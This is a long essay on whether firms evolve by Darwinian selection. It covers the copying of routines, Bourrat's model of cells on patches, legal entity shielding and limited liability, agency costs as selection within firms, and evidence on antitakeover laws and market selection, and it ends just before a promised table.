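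Copying also lets firms combine routines. A bakery can learn purchasing from one rival and scheduling from another, whereas a bankruptcy eliminates a firm's good routines along with its bad ones. Copying is a good answer to the claim that firms have had too few generations, but only a partial one to the argument about information. Spreading a routine from one firm in 1,000 to nearly all of them supplies only about ten bits, so a design of 300 bits would need thirty such episodes, with copies accurate enough for each to build on the last. In practice, people do much of the designing along the way. Nelson himself says that innovation and selection in the economy are to a considerable degree deliberate and often draw on strong knowledge. Yudkowsky therefore seems right about where complicated organizational designs come from, even if counting generations of firms understates how quickly a good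 design can spread.

Treating routines as the lineage also creates a problem, because a routine can spread without being profitable. Hodgson and Knudsen note that people may imitate others for their status. A practice may become common because famous companies use it or because consultants sell it well. And since firms copy what they can observe, they also copy features that had nothing to do with a rival's success. If the most successful bakery in town has blue vans, its rivals may paint theirs blue. Hodgson and Knudsen warn that too much noise in the copying would prevent selection from working, and they leave it as an empirical question whether firms copy accurately enough.

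Some critics, including Reydon and Scholz, deny that populations of organizations are Darwinian. Dollimore replies to Reydon and Scholz that such populations can be Darwinian if one specifies the inheritance mechanism properly, using the distinction between replicators and interactors. That makes the theory coherent, but it does not show that real routines are copied well enough.

### Does anyone know what a routine is?

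Proponents of routines have not agreed on what the word means. Felin and Foss, drawing on a review by Markus Becker, list four candidates: an individual's habit of thought, an individual's visible habit, a group's shared way of thinking, and a visible pattern of interaction. The definition they consider most representative describes a routine as a capability an organization has learned "in response to selective pressures". This makes it true by definition that selection shapes routines, which is what the theory is supposed to show.

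Felin and Foss also object that the theory starts from routines without explaining them through the actions of individuals. Winter answers that he and Nelson did start from individuals, but from people with habits and skills instead of the calculating people of standard theory. He agrees that it is still hard to explain how individuals' habits and skills combine into a complex capability.

The economist Peter Klein asked, in a comment on Foss's post, how anyone could test for routines. One could in principle test how much a brand matters by replacing the entire workforce and keeping the name. This test fails for routines because they are supposed to be held by the staff as a group, beyond any individual, so replacing everyone would destroy them. Gradual replacement would be more informative. If a practice survives after every employee has been replaced, one at a time, the original employees'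 biases cannot explain it. If the same practice collapses when everyone leaves at once, the manual and the brand were not enough to sustain it. McDonald's seems to meet the first condition, but its detailed instructions might explain much of its consistency.

Foss doubts that an evolutionary theory of the firm needs routines. He argues that slow adjustment is enough, and that it can have other causes, such as a deadlock between factions or managers' biases. He is right about Alchian's bakeries. If the owners of the hand bakery cannot agree to buy machines, the wage rise will close it, just as it would if hand baking were a routine. But slow adjustment only preserves the differences between firms long enough for the market to sort them. It does not spread improvements from one firm to another. Cumulative selection requires firms to copy something from one another with reasonable accuracy,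 so a theory without routines would need something else for them to copy.

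## What gives a firm the boundaries and life cycle that selection needs?

Even if bakeries could copy one another perfectly, a market could select among them only if each bakery succeeded or failed as a unit. If a baker keeps the shop's takings and the family's savings in the same box, a gambling debt can close a profitable shop, or an inheritance can keep a hopeless one open. For the market to select on the shop's own performance, its money and equipment must be distinguishable from everybody else's, and it must have an identifiable start and end. Animals have a skin, a birth and a death, and firms get their equivalents largely from the law.

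*Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) points out that groups cannot meet Lewontin's conditions unless they are separate from one another and can reproduce. An ecological scaffold can supply separateness, reproduction and heredity from outside, and a simple computer model shows that little is needed for this to happen.

### Cells on patches

*Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties* (Bourrat, 2022) builds on a model that Bourrat and two collaborators published in 2020. The model has 64 separate patches of food, each founded by a single cell. The cells divide until the food runs low, then die faster than they multiply. At a fixed time, an outside force such as wind or a tide disperses the survivors, and 64 cells drawn at random from all of them found the next 64 patches, each with fresh food. A patch with twice as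 many living cells as another at that time therefore founds, on average, twice as many new patches. The simulation repeats this for 200 rounds.

Let $x$ be the number of cells in a patch, $y$ the food left and $N$ the food at the start, which is enough for a million divisions. If the unit of time is a cell's average lifetime, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta x\frac{y}{N} - x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\beta x\frac{y}{N}$$

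where $\beta$ is the cells' growth rate. The population peaks when the share of food left has fallen to $1/\beta$, because births then only just replace deaths. All cells start with a growth rate of 1.8. One division in fifty produces a cell whose rate is 0.05 higher or lower, up to a ceiling of 2. Leaving mutation out, the equations give these numbers for a patch with one founder:

| Growth rate | Living cells at time 10 | Living cells at time 30 |
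|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | about 2,900 | about 350 |
| 1.4 | about 55 | about 45,000 |

The faster cells peak at about time 16.5 and have nearly died out by time 30, when the slower cells are near their peak. The fast type founds more than fifty times as many new patches as the slow type if dispersal comes at time 10, but the slow type founds more than a hundred times as many as the fast type if it comes at time 30. Likewise, in the simulations, which include mutation, the average growth rate rises to its ceiling with dispersal at time 10 and falls to about 1.4 with dispersal at time 30.

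Yet slow cells lose to fast ones in every patch they share. Both types die at the same rate and eat the same food, so the ratio of fast cells to slow ones rises until the food runs out. Slow cells can win only if they don't share patches with fast ones, which is why it matters that each patch has a single founder. By the time mutants appear in any number, the food is running out. In the Price equation, change within patches raises the average growth rate a little each round, while selection between patches lowers it by more. If cells could move freely between patches, fast cells would invade everywhere and the patches would no longer be separate groups.

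In an extended version of the model, some divisions produce sterile cells, which eat but cannot divide or found a patch, although they help other cells to disperse. The share of divisions that produce sterile cells settles at around 15 per cent when dispersal comes late, but falls to zero when it comes early. Late dispersal can therefore favour members who use resources without contributing in the short run. Similarly, a chain of bakeries may gain from employing people who bake nothing but find good sites for new shops.

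### A firm that lasted one voyage

Medieval merchants used a type of firm, the commenda, that closely resembles a patch. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) describes how one partner funded a trading voyage and the other sailed with the goods. The firm lasted for one voyage, and its assets were those aboard the ship. Neither the investor nor the investor's creditors could withdraw those assets until the ship returned, when the partners sold the cargo, divided the profit in proportions agreed beforehand, and ended the firm.

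A bakery in a town lacks the physical boundary that a hull gives a ship. Its owners can reach its assets every day, and so can the owners' creditors unless a rule stops them. Its work also has no natural end like the end of a voyage. A permanent business with several owners therefore needs an artificial boundary and an artificial life cycle.

### Whose ovens are they?

Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* that a firm needs managers with the authority to commit it to contracts, and a pool of assets that its creditors can claim if it breaks them. A sole trader already has the authority and the assets as an individual. When founders incorporate a company, the law treats it as a separate person that can own property and sign contracts in its own name, and the date of incorporation is its legal birth. Incorporation used to be rare. The English Parliament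 granted only ten company charters between 1630 and 1680, and did not let founders incorporate as of right until 1844. New York had passed a general incorporation law in 1811.

A separate name does little for a bakery if its owners' personal creditors can take the ovens. Entity shielding is the set of rules that protects a firm's assets from those creditors. Under weak entity shielding, the firm's own creditors get paid from its assets first, and the owners' personal creditors can claim only what is left. Strong entity shielding also prevents owners and their personal creditors from forcing the firm to liquidate. Complete entity shielding, found in charities, gives personal creditors no claim on the firm's assets.

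Hansmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary Florentine merchant who is a partner in a cloth works in Florence, a trading house in Bruges and a bank in Rome. Without entity shielding, if the trading house fails, its creditors can claim assets in Florence on equal terms with the cloth works' own suppliers. A wool seller in Florence would therefore have to investigate all three businesses before giving credit to the cloth works. Although the example was not meant to show this, the arrangement would also weaken selection, because if bad trades in Bruges can close a well-run cloth works, closures depend less on how cloth works are run.

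Owners would struggle to protect the firm's assets from their personal lenders by contract alone. Each owner would have to persuade every personal lender to give up any claim on the firm. An owner who did so would pay more for personal loans, while all the owners would share the benefit of cheaper credit for the firm. Owners would therefore be tempted to leave this waiver out of their loan agreements, and the others would find it hard to check. This is a convincing argument that entity shielding needs a rule of property law that binds lenders who never agreed to it.

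### Before and after 1683

In the sixteenth century, an insolvent English trader's assets went to whichever creditors sued first. From 1542, Parliament allowed creditors to share the assets in proportion to their claims, but creditors made little use of the system at first. In *Craven v. Knight* (1683), the Court of Chancery held that a bankrupt partnership's assets must go first to the partnership's creditors, and that the partners' personal creditors could have only the surplus.

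Suppose Ann and Ben own a bakery in equal shares. The bakery has assets of 1,000 and owes a miller 600. Ann also owes 900 on a failed shipping venture and has only her share of the bakery to pay it with.

| Rule | The miller gets | Ann's creditor gets | The bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, if Ann's creditor is first and takes half the assets | 500 | 500 | closes |
| Weak entity shielding | 600 | 200 | closes if Ann's creditor insists |
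| Strong entity shielding | payment as usual | Ann's shares | carries on |

Under the old rule, the miller would have to pursue the partners for the missing 100. The 1683 rule protects the miller but not necessarily the bakery. Early American partnerships had the same weakness. American courts, including one in New York in 1820, held that a partner's personal creditor could demand immediate liquidation even when the partners had agreed to stay together for a fixed term. Judges came to see that this destroyed going-concern value, which is what a business is worth as a working whole beyond the price of its parts. In the late nineteenth century they began issuing orders that diverted the partner's income to the creditor and left the business running.

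The change in 1683 may have been less abrupt than it looks. The recorded opinion does not clearly explain the decision, and Hansmann and colleagues concede that the merchants who sat on bankruptcy commissions may already have been applying the rule informally. They also think the rule could not have come much earlier, since a court cannot rank creditors by type of claim while the fastest creditor gets paid first.

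Strong entity shielding matters for heredity as well as for the boundary. A forced sale disperses the bakery's night-shift workers, who are the only people who know some of its routines. By keeping staff and equipment together, strong entity shielding helps the bakery stay similar from one year to the next.

### Failure, death and survival

Limited liability, the reverse of entity shielding, protects the owners' personal property from the firm's creditors. Owners can lose only what they invested, and the creditors bear any further loss. Suppose a company has assets of 600 and owes 500, so the owners' stake is 100. A project is equally likely to gain 300 or lose 400, an average loss of 50. With limited liability, the owners end up with either 400 or nothing, so the average value of their stake rises to 200. If they were personally liable for the unpaid 300, the average would fall to 50. Limited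 liability therefore encourages some bad gambles, but it also adds to the variety that selection needs, because it makes people readier to found firms and try unusual methods, and lets them try again after a failure.

Limited liability is less important than entity shielding. Owners can get much of its effect by contract, as many English companies tried to do by putting "limited" in their names before Parliament made it generally available in 1855. Capping liability can also make it harder for a firm to borrow. In 1310 Siena, then the leading banking city in Europe, made each partner liable only for a proportional share of the firm's debts. By the time Siena repealed the law in 1342, Florence had taken its place, a change Hansmann and colleagues attribute to the law. They observe that firms can prosper without limited liability, while significant modern enterprises without entity shielding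 are almost unknown.

Perpetual existence lets a firm outlive its members. An English partnership dissolved when a partner died, which must have been a serious handicap for large ones. If each partner has a 3 per cent chance of dying in a given year, the chance that a death dissolves the partnership that year is 6 per cent with two partners, 26 per cent with ten, and 95 per cent with a hundred. When a shareholder in a joint stock company died, the shares passed to the heirs. The early overseas trading companies divided up the cargo after each voyage, much like a commenda, until the Dutch government granted the Dutch East India Company perpetual existence in 1623. Its shareholders lost the right to withdraw their money but gained the right to sell their shares without the other owners' consent.

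A firm that can exist indefinitely also needs a procedure for ending it. In medieval Italy, only an individual merchant could formally go bankrupt. If one partner failed to pay a partnership's debt, the court declared all the partners bankrupt, including those who were solvent. Modern insolvency law applies to the company itself. When a company can't pay its debts, a court can stop individual creditors from seizing its assets, have the assets sold and share out the proceeds, after which the company ceases to exist. Governments sometimes prevent this by covering the company's losses.

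### One firm or several?

Unlike the patches in the model, firms can merge and can contain other firms. A merged firm has two parents and two sets of routines. A firm can also divide itself into subsidiaries, which it owns but whose assets and debts are legally separate. Hansmann and Kraakman explain this as entity shielding applied again inside the firm, so that a lender who understands hotels can lend to the hotel business without studying the oil business. The Medici did something similar when they set up each branch of their bank as its own partnership, with the family as senior partner in each.

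In a franchise, the outlets may be separate companies with separate owners, although they all follow the same manual. One outlet can go bankrupt without the others, but the market tests nearly the same routines in all of them. Reorganization also makes it harder to say when a firm has died. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, creditors can accept less than the company owes them, often in exchange for shares, while the business keeps trading. The old owners may lose everything even though customers notice no change, so a firm can die as an investment while its routines survive.

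No single definition of the firm will suit every question. Hodgson and Knudsen's test of which things disappear together is a reasonable guide. By that test, the firm is sometimes a subsidiary and sometimes the whole group. Counting registered companies is easier, but it can record a death when a group has only reorganized its legal entities.

Firms also don't all disperse at the same time, but the model can accommodate some of this variation. When the time to dispersal varies randomly between patches around an average of 30, the growth rate still falls, though more slowly and to a slightly higher level. How long creditors and investors wait before judging a firm may matter more. A lender who wants the money back within a year may favour a bakery that saves on maintenance, while one who waits ten years may favour one that maintains its ovens.

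### Firms that help to write the rules

Firms can influence the legal part of their environment by lobbying legislatures. Hansmann and colleagues attribute Parliament's reluctance to grant charters partly to established firms that wanted protection from well-financed newcomers. From the 1680s, some businesses that could not get a charter combined a partnership with a trust. A trust's assets were already safe from the trustees' personal creditors, so the combination gave these businesses strong entity shielding without Parliament's permission. In 1720 Parliament banned such companies from selling shares, but the authorities tried to enforce the ban only once in the rest of the century, and the companies flourished.

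In the United States, firms can also choose which state's corporate law governs them, because a company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. States earn fees and taxes from incorporations. Nineteenth-century states generally did not allow one corporation to own shares in another. New Jersey dropped this restriction around 1890 and attracted many of the largest companies, which could then build groups of subsidiaries. After New Jersey tightened its laws in 1913, Delaware became the leading state for incorporation, and most large listed American companies are now incorporated there.

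The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that this competition was a race to the bottom, because managers choose the state and prefer rules that favour managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, also a law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad rules, so managers would have reason to choose good ones. His argument seems strongest for a company about to raise money and weaker for one that can fund its own expansion. The choice of state mostly affects relations between managers and shareholders. Reincorporating in Delaware doesn't increase a company's sales, and a company can't escape bankruptcy law by changing states because that law is federal, although it may have some choice of court.

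Biology has a partial parallel in the cells Bourrat and colleagues discuss, whose waste builds up around their food until it traps them in separate groups. The cells have made this scaffold themselves, but it still constrains them, much as company law constrains firms that lobbied for it. Unlike cells, firms can foresee whom a rule will help, and the largest firms have the most to spend on changing it.

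### What if the law disappeared?

Any collection of things can look like a unit of selection if an observer draws a line around it. A street of thrifty bakeries may do better than a street of wasteful ones, but only because each bakery does better. Bourrat calls groups of this kind pseudo-Darwinian. Groups are Darwinian-like if their variation, differential success and heredity come from their surroundings, and Darwinian if their own internal mechanisms produce these properties. The practical test is to remove the external support and see whether the groups hold together.

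Groups that began with a scaffold can sometimes pass this test. In Bourrat's own model, cells that grow slowly also stay put and resist invaders, as they would if they spent some of their energy making glue. Bourrat removed the scaffold after 1,500 cell generations, and under some conditions the groups persisted.

Firms can hold together to some extent without company law. Medieval Italian partnerships grew out of households, and partners often promised not to join any other partnership, which gave the firm some protection from debts a partner might run up elsewhere. If company law vanished, small firms run by people who trust one another would probably survive, but a corporation with a million shareholders probably would not. A modern company is therefore somewhere between Darwinian-like and Darwinian, and the larger and more anonymous its ownership, the more it depends on the law.

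The remaining requirement is heredity, which company law does little to provide. In the patch model, each new patch grows from a single cell of its parent patch, so it resembles the parent and its members stay nearly identical. A company, by contrast, can start with people from a dozen different employers and keeps hiring outsiders for as long as it exists.

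## When does employees' self-interest undo selection on the firm?

A bakery that keeps hiring outsiders takes on people with careers of their own, whose interests may differ from the bakery's. A shop manager may give a job to an incompetent nephew, and a baker competing for promotion may keep a good recipe secret. Economists use the term agency costs for the losses that arise when people or systems acting for a firm pursue other ends, and for the cost of preventing this.

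Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divide agency costs into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the owner spends on watching and steering the manager, including through budgets, pay schemes and rules. Bonding costs are what the manager spends on reassuring the owner, for example by having the accounts audited. The residual loss is what the owner still loses because the manager's decisions don't serve the owner best. If a bakery's owner spends 3,000 a year on stocktaking, the manager pays 1,000 for an audit, and the residual loss is 6,000, agency costs are 10,000 a year.

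A founder who owns all of a bakery bears the full cost of an office carpet priced at 1,000. After selling 60 per cent of the shares, the founder bears only 400, so more carpets seem worth buying. Investors who foresee this pay less for the shares, which gives the founder a reason to accept monitoring. Jensen and Meckling argue that these agency costs do not show that the corporation is inefficient, because nobody can get perfect obedience for free and the founder gains capital in return. They mostly discuss owners and top managers but note that the problem occurs at every level of the firm, since top managers cannot fully control their subordinates either. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) extends the problem to algorithms that act for a firm.

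### Selection at two levels

The same conflict can be described as selection. Between-firm selection happens when some firms succeed more than others, and within-firm selection happens when some people, practices or agents succeed more than others inside one firm. If the bakers who blame others for burnt bread are the ones promoted, they will train the next recruits, and blaming others will become more common. Likewise, a department that is good at winning budgets will grow whether or not it earns anything. The psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem in the title of a 1994 chapter as selection among individuals and face-to-face groups undermining selection on the firm.

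The Price equation can handle both levels. Its second term was the change inside firms, and applying the equation again within each firm splits that term in two. Let $p_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ in firm $j$ cooperates and 0 otherwise, where cooperating means working in ways that help the firm grow even when something else would do more for one's own career. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of jobs next year held by that person or by recruits who take after them. A firm's growth factor $W_j$ is the average of $w_{ij}$ over its staff, and $p_j$ is its cooperative share. Then

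$$\Delta\bar{p} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_j, p_j)}{\bar{W}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_j(w_{ij}, p_{ij})\right]}{\bar{W}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_{ij}\,\Delta p_{ij})}{\bar{W}}$$

The first term is selection between firms, the second is selection within them, and the third is the effect of people changing their own behaviour.

Two hypothetical bakeries, East and West, have 1,000 staff each. At East 80 per cent cooperate, and at West 20 per cent do. East grows by 20 per cent and West shrinks by 20 per cent.

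| Cooperative staff | East | West | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 50% |
| After a year, if careers have no effect | 960 of 1,200 | 160 of 800 | 56% |
| If careers cut each firm's share by 5 points | 900 of 1,200 | 120 of 800 | 51% |
| If careers cut each firm's share by 7 points | 876 of 1,200 | 104 of 800 | 49% |

Selection between the bakeries adds 6 points, so employees' self-interest undoes it once careers take away more than 6. When careers take away 5, cooperators do worse than self-serving staff at both bakeries. At East, self-serving staff increase by 50 per cent and cooperators by only 12.5 per cent. At West, self-serving staff fall by 15 per cent and cooperators by 40 per cent. The total number of cooperators still rises from 1,000 to 1,020, because most of them work at East, which is growing.

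The 6-point gain from selection between the bakeries depends on how much they differ in cooperation. In this example, each extra point of cooperation goes with two-thirds of a percentage point more growth. If the bakeries had started at 60 and 40 per cent cooperation and this relationship had stayed the same, selection between them would have added only 0.7 points, and even a slight career advantage for self-serving staff would have outweighed it.

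The gain in the 5-point case also doesn't last. If the growth factors stay the same and career incentives keep lowering each bakery's cooperative share by 5 points a year until nobody there cooperates, the overall share is 51.5 per cent after two years, 50.1 after four and 48.6 after five. By then East has 88 per cent of the jobs, so the market has little left to select between, and East's own cooperative share has fallen to 55 per cent. Selection between firms can keep up with these losses only if something restores the differences between firms, such as new firms founded by people who already work well together.

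Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* gives an example that includes selection between firms but leaves out the employtee self-interest that opposes it. It describes four firms with 20 staff each, of whom 20, 15, 10 and 5 cooperate. Twice in a row, the least productive firm closes and the most productive one expands to fill its place, so the number of cooperators rises from 50 to 65 and then to 75 out of 80. No employee changes behaviour, even though a self-serving employee in the second firm earns 12.5 and a cooperative one 7.5. A reader made a similar objection in the comments, writing that selection on groups usually prevails only when groups differ greatly, members of each group are alike, few of them move, and groups often die out.

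Some evidence suggests that management varies widely within firms. For *What Drives Differences in Management Practices* (2019), Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey about 35,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and again in 2015. They found that 40 per cent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Management practices also accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation in productivity. A market that tests only a firm's total profit cannot select directly on the differences between its plants, because a well-run plant's profits can cover a badly run plant's losses. Whether the badly run plant closes or improves depends on head office.

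### How managers select

Profits and losses go to firms, and employees receive only what the firm's accounts and pay rules pass on to them. In *Selection*, a chapter of *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation*, Levinthal therefore describes the firm as an artificial selection environment. Managers expand some projects and end others, much as a breeder chooses which animals to keep. Their criteria may differ from what the market rewards.

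Intel, the chip maker, applied the market's test when allocating factory capacity but not when allocating research money. According to research by Robert Burgelman that Levinthal cites, Intel allocated factory capacity by profit margin, and so moved production from memory chips to the more profitable logic chips. But it allocated research money according to its strategy, which still described Intel as a memory company, so most of the research budget went to memory chips. This could happen without any employee acting selfishly.

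Even a firm that wants to select for profit has trouble measuring it. Several departments usually contribute to one sale, and a project's early results may be a poor guide to its eventual value. A manager who promotes people for early wins will favour projects that succeed early. Levinthal also warns that a firm that tries a thousand ideas but judges them all by a single criterion will end up with little variety. Some companies, including 3M and Google, have let staff spend part of their time on projects of their own choosing. But a successful project eventually needs more money, and its supporters still have to persuade head office to provide it.

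Managers have several ways to weaken selection for self-serving behaviour. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organizations with outside owners survive partly because they separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. A shop manager who wants to open a second shop must then convince someone whose career doesn't depend on it. This separation works less well if the manager and the approver expect to exchange favours.

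Profit sharing gives employees a stake in the firm's success, but each person's stake shrinks as the firm grows. If 100 employees share a fifth of the profit equally, one who wastes $1,000 of the firm's money loses only $2. Profit sharing can still help if colleagues object to the waste, since together they lose $198. But each of them would save only $2 by objecting.

Promotion rules more directly affect which employees succeed. *Universal Darwinism from the bottom up* (Stoelhorst, 2008) lists them as one of four pressures on employees, along with pay, the opinion of peers, and orders from superiors. People respond to all four because they want money and status. These pressures can conflict. For example, a bakery may pay a bonus for reporting broken equipment while workers on the night shift shun anyone who makes the shift look bad.

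Culture may restrain much of the self-interest that monitoring cannot. Stoelhorst, in *An Evolutionary Theory of the Firm*, argues that people evolved moral sentiments that make them honour a role and follow a group's norms, and that firms rely on these sentiments to hold self-interest in check. The firm's status as a legal person then allows competition at a second level, that of the firm itself. This plausibly explains why firms can function without constant monitoring, but it doesn't show that the norms people follow will be good for the firm, because a night shift that protects its idle members is also following a norm.

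All these measures cost something. Stoelhorst's condition is that a group's advantage over other groups must exceed the cost of suppressing competition among its members. Suppose East spends enough on monitoring to hold its cooperative share at 80 per cent, and this reduces its growth factor from 1.2 to 1.1. An identical bakery without monitoring starts with a growth factor of 1.2, but its cooperative share falls by 5 percentage points a year, which lowers its growth factor by about 0.033 a year. The bakery without monitoring is larger until East overtakes it in the seventh year. A lender who compares their sizes after three years would back the bakery where cooperation is declining, much as early dispersal favoured the fast cells in the patch model.

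### Does competition discipline managers?

Competition removes only those agency costs that some rival has learned to avoid. If rivals undercut a wasteful firm, its managers must stop wasting money or lose the firm, and Friedman and others inferred that agency costs could not survive strong competition. Jensen and Meckling reply that a firm is safe as long as its competitors' agency costs are at least as high as its own. Enke's argument has the same limit, because competition only pushes firms to match the best of them.

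Jensen and Meckling also argue that monopoly does not increase agency costs, because a monopoly's owners gain as much from sensible monitoring as other firms' owners do. The market for firms also restrains managers. An investor who thinks a company's managers are wasteful can buy the company, replace them and keep the savings. This is called a hostile takeover if the managers oppose it.

From the mid-1980s, many American states made hostile takeovers harder by passing business combination laws. These laws typically bar a buyer without the board's approval from merging with the company or selling its assets for several years, which makes it hard to repay the money borrowed for the purchase. The laws let economists study how managers behave when the threat of a takeover is weaker.

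Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life*, used data on individual plants to study state antitakeover laws. A company is covered by the law of the state where it is incorporated, which may not be where its plants are. They could therefore compare plants in the same state whose owners came under different laws, so that a local recession would not distort the result. After the laws passed, wages rose at protected firms, especially for white-collar workers. These firms closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that managers may prefer a quiet life to expanding their firms.

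This result shows why it matters to define cooperation by its effect on the firm. Higher pay and fewer closures probably made relations with staff more peaceful, but the firms became less productive. The fall in closures also suggests that managers were selecting less strictly among their own plants.

In *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries*, Giroud and Mueller (2010) asked whether competition could replace the threat of a takeover. They compared the effect of the same anti-takeover laws in industries with more and less competition. Operating performance fell significantly in non-competitive industries but did not change significantly in competitive ones. They attributed the fall to managers' wish for a quiet life, citing evidence from input costs, wages and overheads. In an earlier draft (2007), they took the pattern as support for a stronger hypothesis, which they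 associate with Alchian, Friedman and George Stigler, that managerial slack cannot survive in a competitive industry.

The pattern is evidence against the claim that monopoly makes no difference, at least when the law has weakened the owners' usual remedy. But it doesn't refute Jensen and Meckling on competition. The study measures the slack that protected firms added after the laws passed, while their rivals in other states had no new protection. It doesn't measure the slack that all of these firms already shared. It also doesn't separate selection from foresight, since managers in competitive industries may have stayed careful because they foresaw the risk of bankruptcy.

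Later work has made the evidence look weaker. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, show that the effect of an antitakeover law depends on the state's other laws, the defences a company already had, and major court decisions. Studies of these laws need them to be an outside event, but for many companies they were not. A company that lobbied for protection, for example, may already have been doing badly. Karpoff and Wittry find that this context greatly affects the results of such studies, though they still think the laws gave some firms extra protection. In a review, they add that takeover defences have costs and benefits, which vary between firms and over a firm's life.

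These problems also affect Giroud and Mueller's study, which relies on the same laws. But the errors would have to be concentrated in non-competitive industries to produce the contrast they found. That could happen if large firms with few rivals did most of the lobbying. The evidence therefore moderately supports the idea that competition limits additional slack, but hardly supports the idea that it eliminates agency costs.

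### Employees who learn, bargain and leave

Arguments about office politics often cite William Muir's experiment with hens. He bred one line from the individual hens that laid the most eggs, and another from the whole cages of nine that laid the most in total. After six generations, the hens in the first line attacked one another and their egg production had collapsed, while production in the second line had risen by 160 per cent. Evonomics' *Jeff Bezos Got Darwinism All Wrong* concludes from this that Amazon's practice of ranking its staff and dismissing the lowest would encourage disruptive, self-serving behaviour.

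Muir's hen experiment shows that selecting individuals for output can lower the output of the group. It is weaker evidence about Amazon, whose enormous growth suggests that any harm was not fatal. Unlike the hens, which passed their aggression to their chicks, employees leave no offspring in the firm. Ranking can make an office nastier by changing who stays and by teaching the people already there that sabotage is rewarded.

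Stoelhorst treats such learning as selection too, because each person has a repertoire of possible behaviours and keeps those that bring money or status. This keeps the Darwinian vocabulary, but the change now belongs in the third term of the two-level equation, not the second, and it needs a different remedy. A firm needs to choose different people if self-serving people are winning the promotions, but if ordinary people are learning to be self-serving, it needs to change what it rewards, and the same staff may then behave better within months.

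Employees, unlike cells, can also bargain for compensation before doing something that helps the group but hurts them. A baker, for example, can agree to train a rival for promotion in return for a bonus. ProSocial World's *Darwin's Invisible Hand* (2013) therefore recommends aligning the interests of individuals and groups instead of looking for a compromise between them. Where contracts can do this cheaply, selection among employees and selection among firms no longer favor conflicting behavior.

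Employees can also leave, which may weaken or strengthen selection between firms. Suppose a random tenth of East's staff swap places with a random tenth of West's before the year begins. The share of cooperators becomes 74 per cent at East and 26 per cent at West, and the contribution of between-firm selection falls from 6 points to 3.8. If instead 100 self-serving employees move from East to West and 100 cooperators move from West to East, the shares become 90 and 10 per cent, and the contribution rises to 10.7. Cooperators have good reason to look for one another, but self-serving people would also like to work among cooperators, so the outcome depends largely on how well an employer can tell them apart at an interview.

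Stoelhorst describes membership of a firm as part-time, temporary and voluntary, which helps firms recruit on a large scale. It also means that a firm's failure is seldom as serious for its staff as an animal's death is for its cells. A manager who ruins a bakery may already have a better job elsewhere. But Levinthal notes that people often leave to found companies because they could not persuade their employer to pursue an idea. Their departure lets the market test an idea that the firm had rejected.

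## How strongly do real markets select?

When a manager leaves to found a firm on a rejected idea, the effect on the industry depends on how quickly better firms take business from worse ones. The examples so far have assumed a speed, but since the 1990s economists have estimated it from census and accounting records covering thousands of factories and firms. They mostly study productivity, or output per unit of input, because they can compare it across a whole industry and a productive firm should have lower costs.

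### A selection coefficient for firms

The replicator equation, which economists borrowed from biology, is the simplest model of how market shares respond:

$$\Delta s_i = \lambda\, s_i\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

Here $s_i$ is firm $i$'s market share, $\pi_i$ is its productivity, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average productivity, weighted by market share. A firm's share grows in proportion to its productivity lead over the average. The selection coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much faster a share grows for each extra unit of productivity. If $\lambda$ is zero, more productive firms grow no faster than others, and if it is negative, they lose share. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) uses a more general version, in which growth can be any increasing function of the lead.

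Suppose two firms produce 10 and 6 units per hour of work, and each accounts for half the hours worked. Average productivity is 8. If the shares move to 60 and 40 per cent, the average rises to 8.4, although neither firm has improved. The better firm led the average by 2 and its share grew by a fifth, so $\lambda$ is 0.2/2 = 0.1. In the next period its lead falls to 1.6, so with the same $\lambda$ its share grows by 16 per cent, to 69.6 per cent, and the average reaches 8.78.

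The gain in each period equals $\lambda$ times the variance of productivity. This is the selection term of the Price equation, with $\lambda$ as the slope. The variance falls from 4 at the start to 3.84 after one period, and the gains shrink with it as the better firm takes over the market.

### Splitting up productivity growth

In real industries, firms also improve, open and close while shares are shifting. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, separate these changes as follows:

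$$\Delta \bar{\pi} = \sum_{C} s_i\,\Delta \pi_i + \sum_{C} (\pi_i - \bar{\pi})\,\Delta s_i + \sum_{C} \Delta \pi_i\,\Delta s_i + \sum_{N} s_i'(\pi_i' - \bar{\pi}) - \sum_{X} s_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

$C$ stands for continuing producers, $N$ for new ones and $X$ for those that exit. A prime marks a value at the end of the period, and unprimed values are from the start. The first term is the within effect, the improvement from continuing producers with their shares held at starting values. The second is the between effect, which comes from share shifting towards producers that were already better than average. The third, the cross effect, is positive when the producers that improve also gain share. The last two terms are the effects of entry and exit.

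A second method, which Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev used for Israeli industry, replaces starting values with averages of the start and the end. This divides the cross effect equally between the within and between effects. Suppose the better firm in the example also raises its productivity from 10 to 12 while its share grows to 60 per cent. The average rises from 8 to 9.6. Under the first method, the within effect is 1.0, the between effect 0.4 and the cross effect 0.2. Under the second, the within effect is 1.1 and the between effect 0.5. Selection therefore accounts for 25 per cent of the rise under the first method and 31 per cent under the second.

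### American factories from 1977 to 1992

Foster and colleagues applied both methods to the US Census of Manufactures. They measured labour productivity, which is output per hour of labour, and multifactor productivity, which compares output with a weighted combination of labour, capital and materials. In the average industry, multifactor productivity rose by about 10 per cent between 1977 and 1987, and labour productivity by about 21 per cent. The table shows how much of the growth each effect accounted for.

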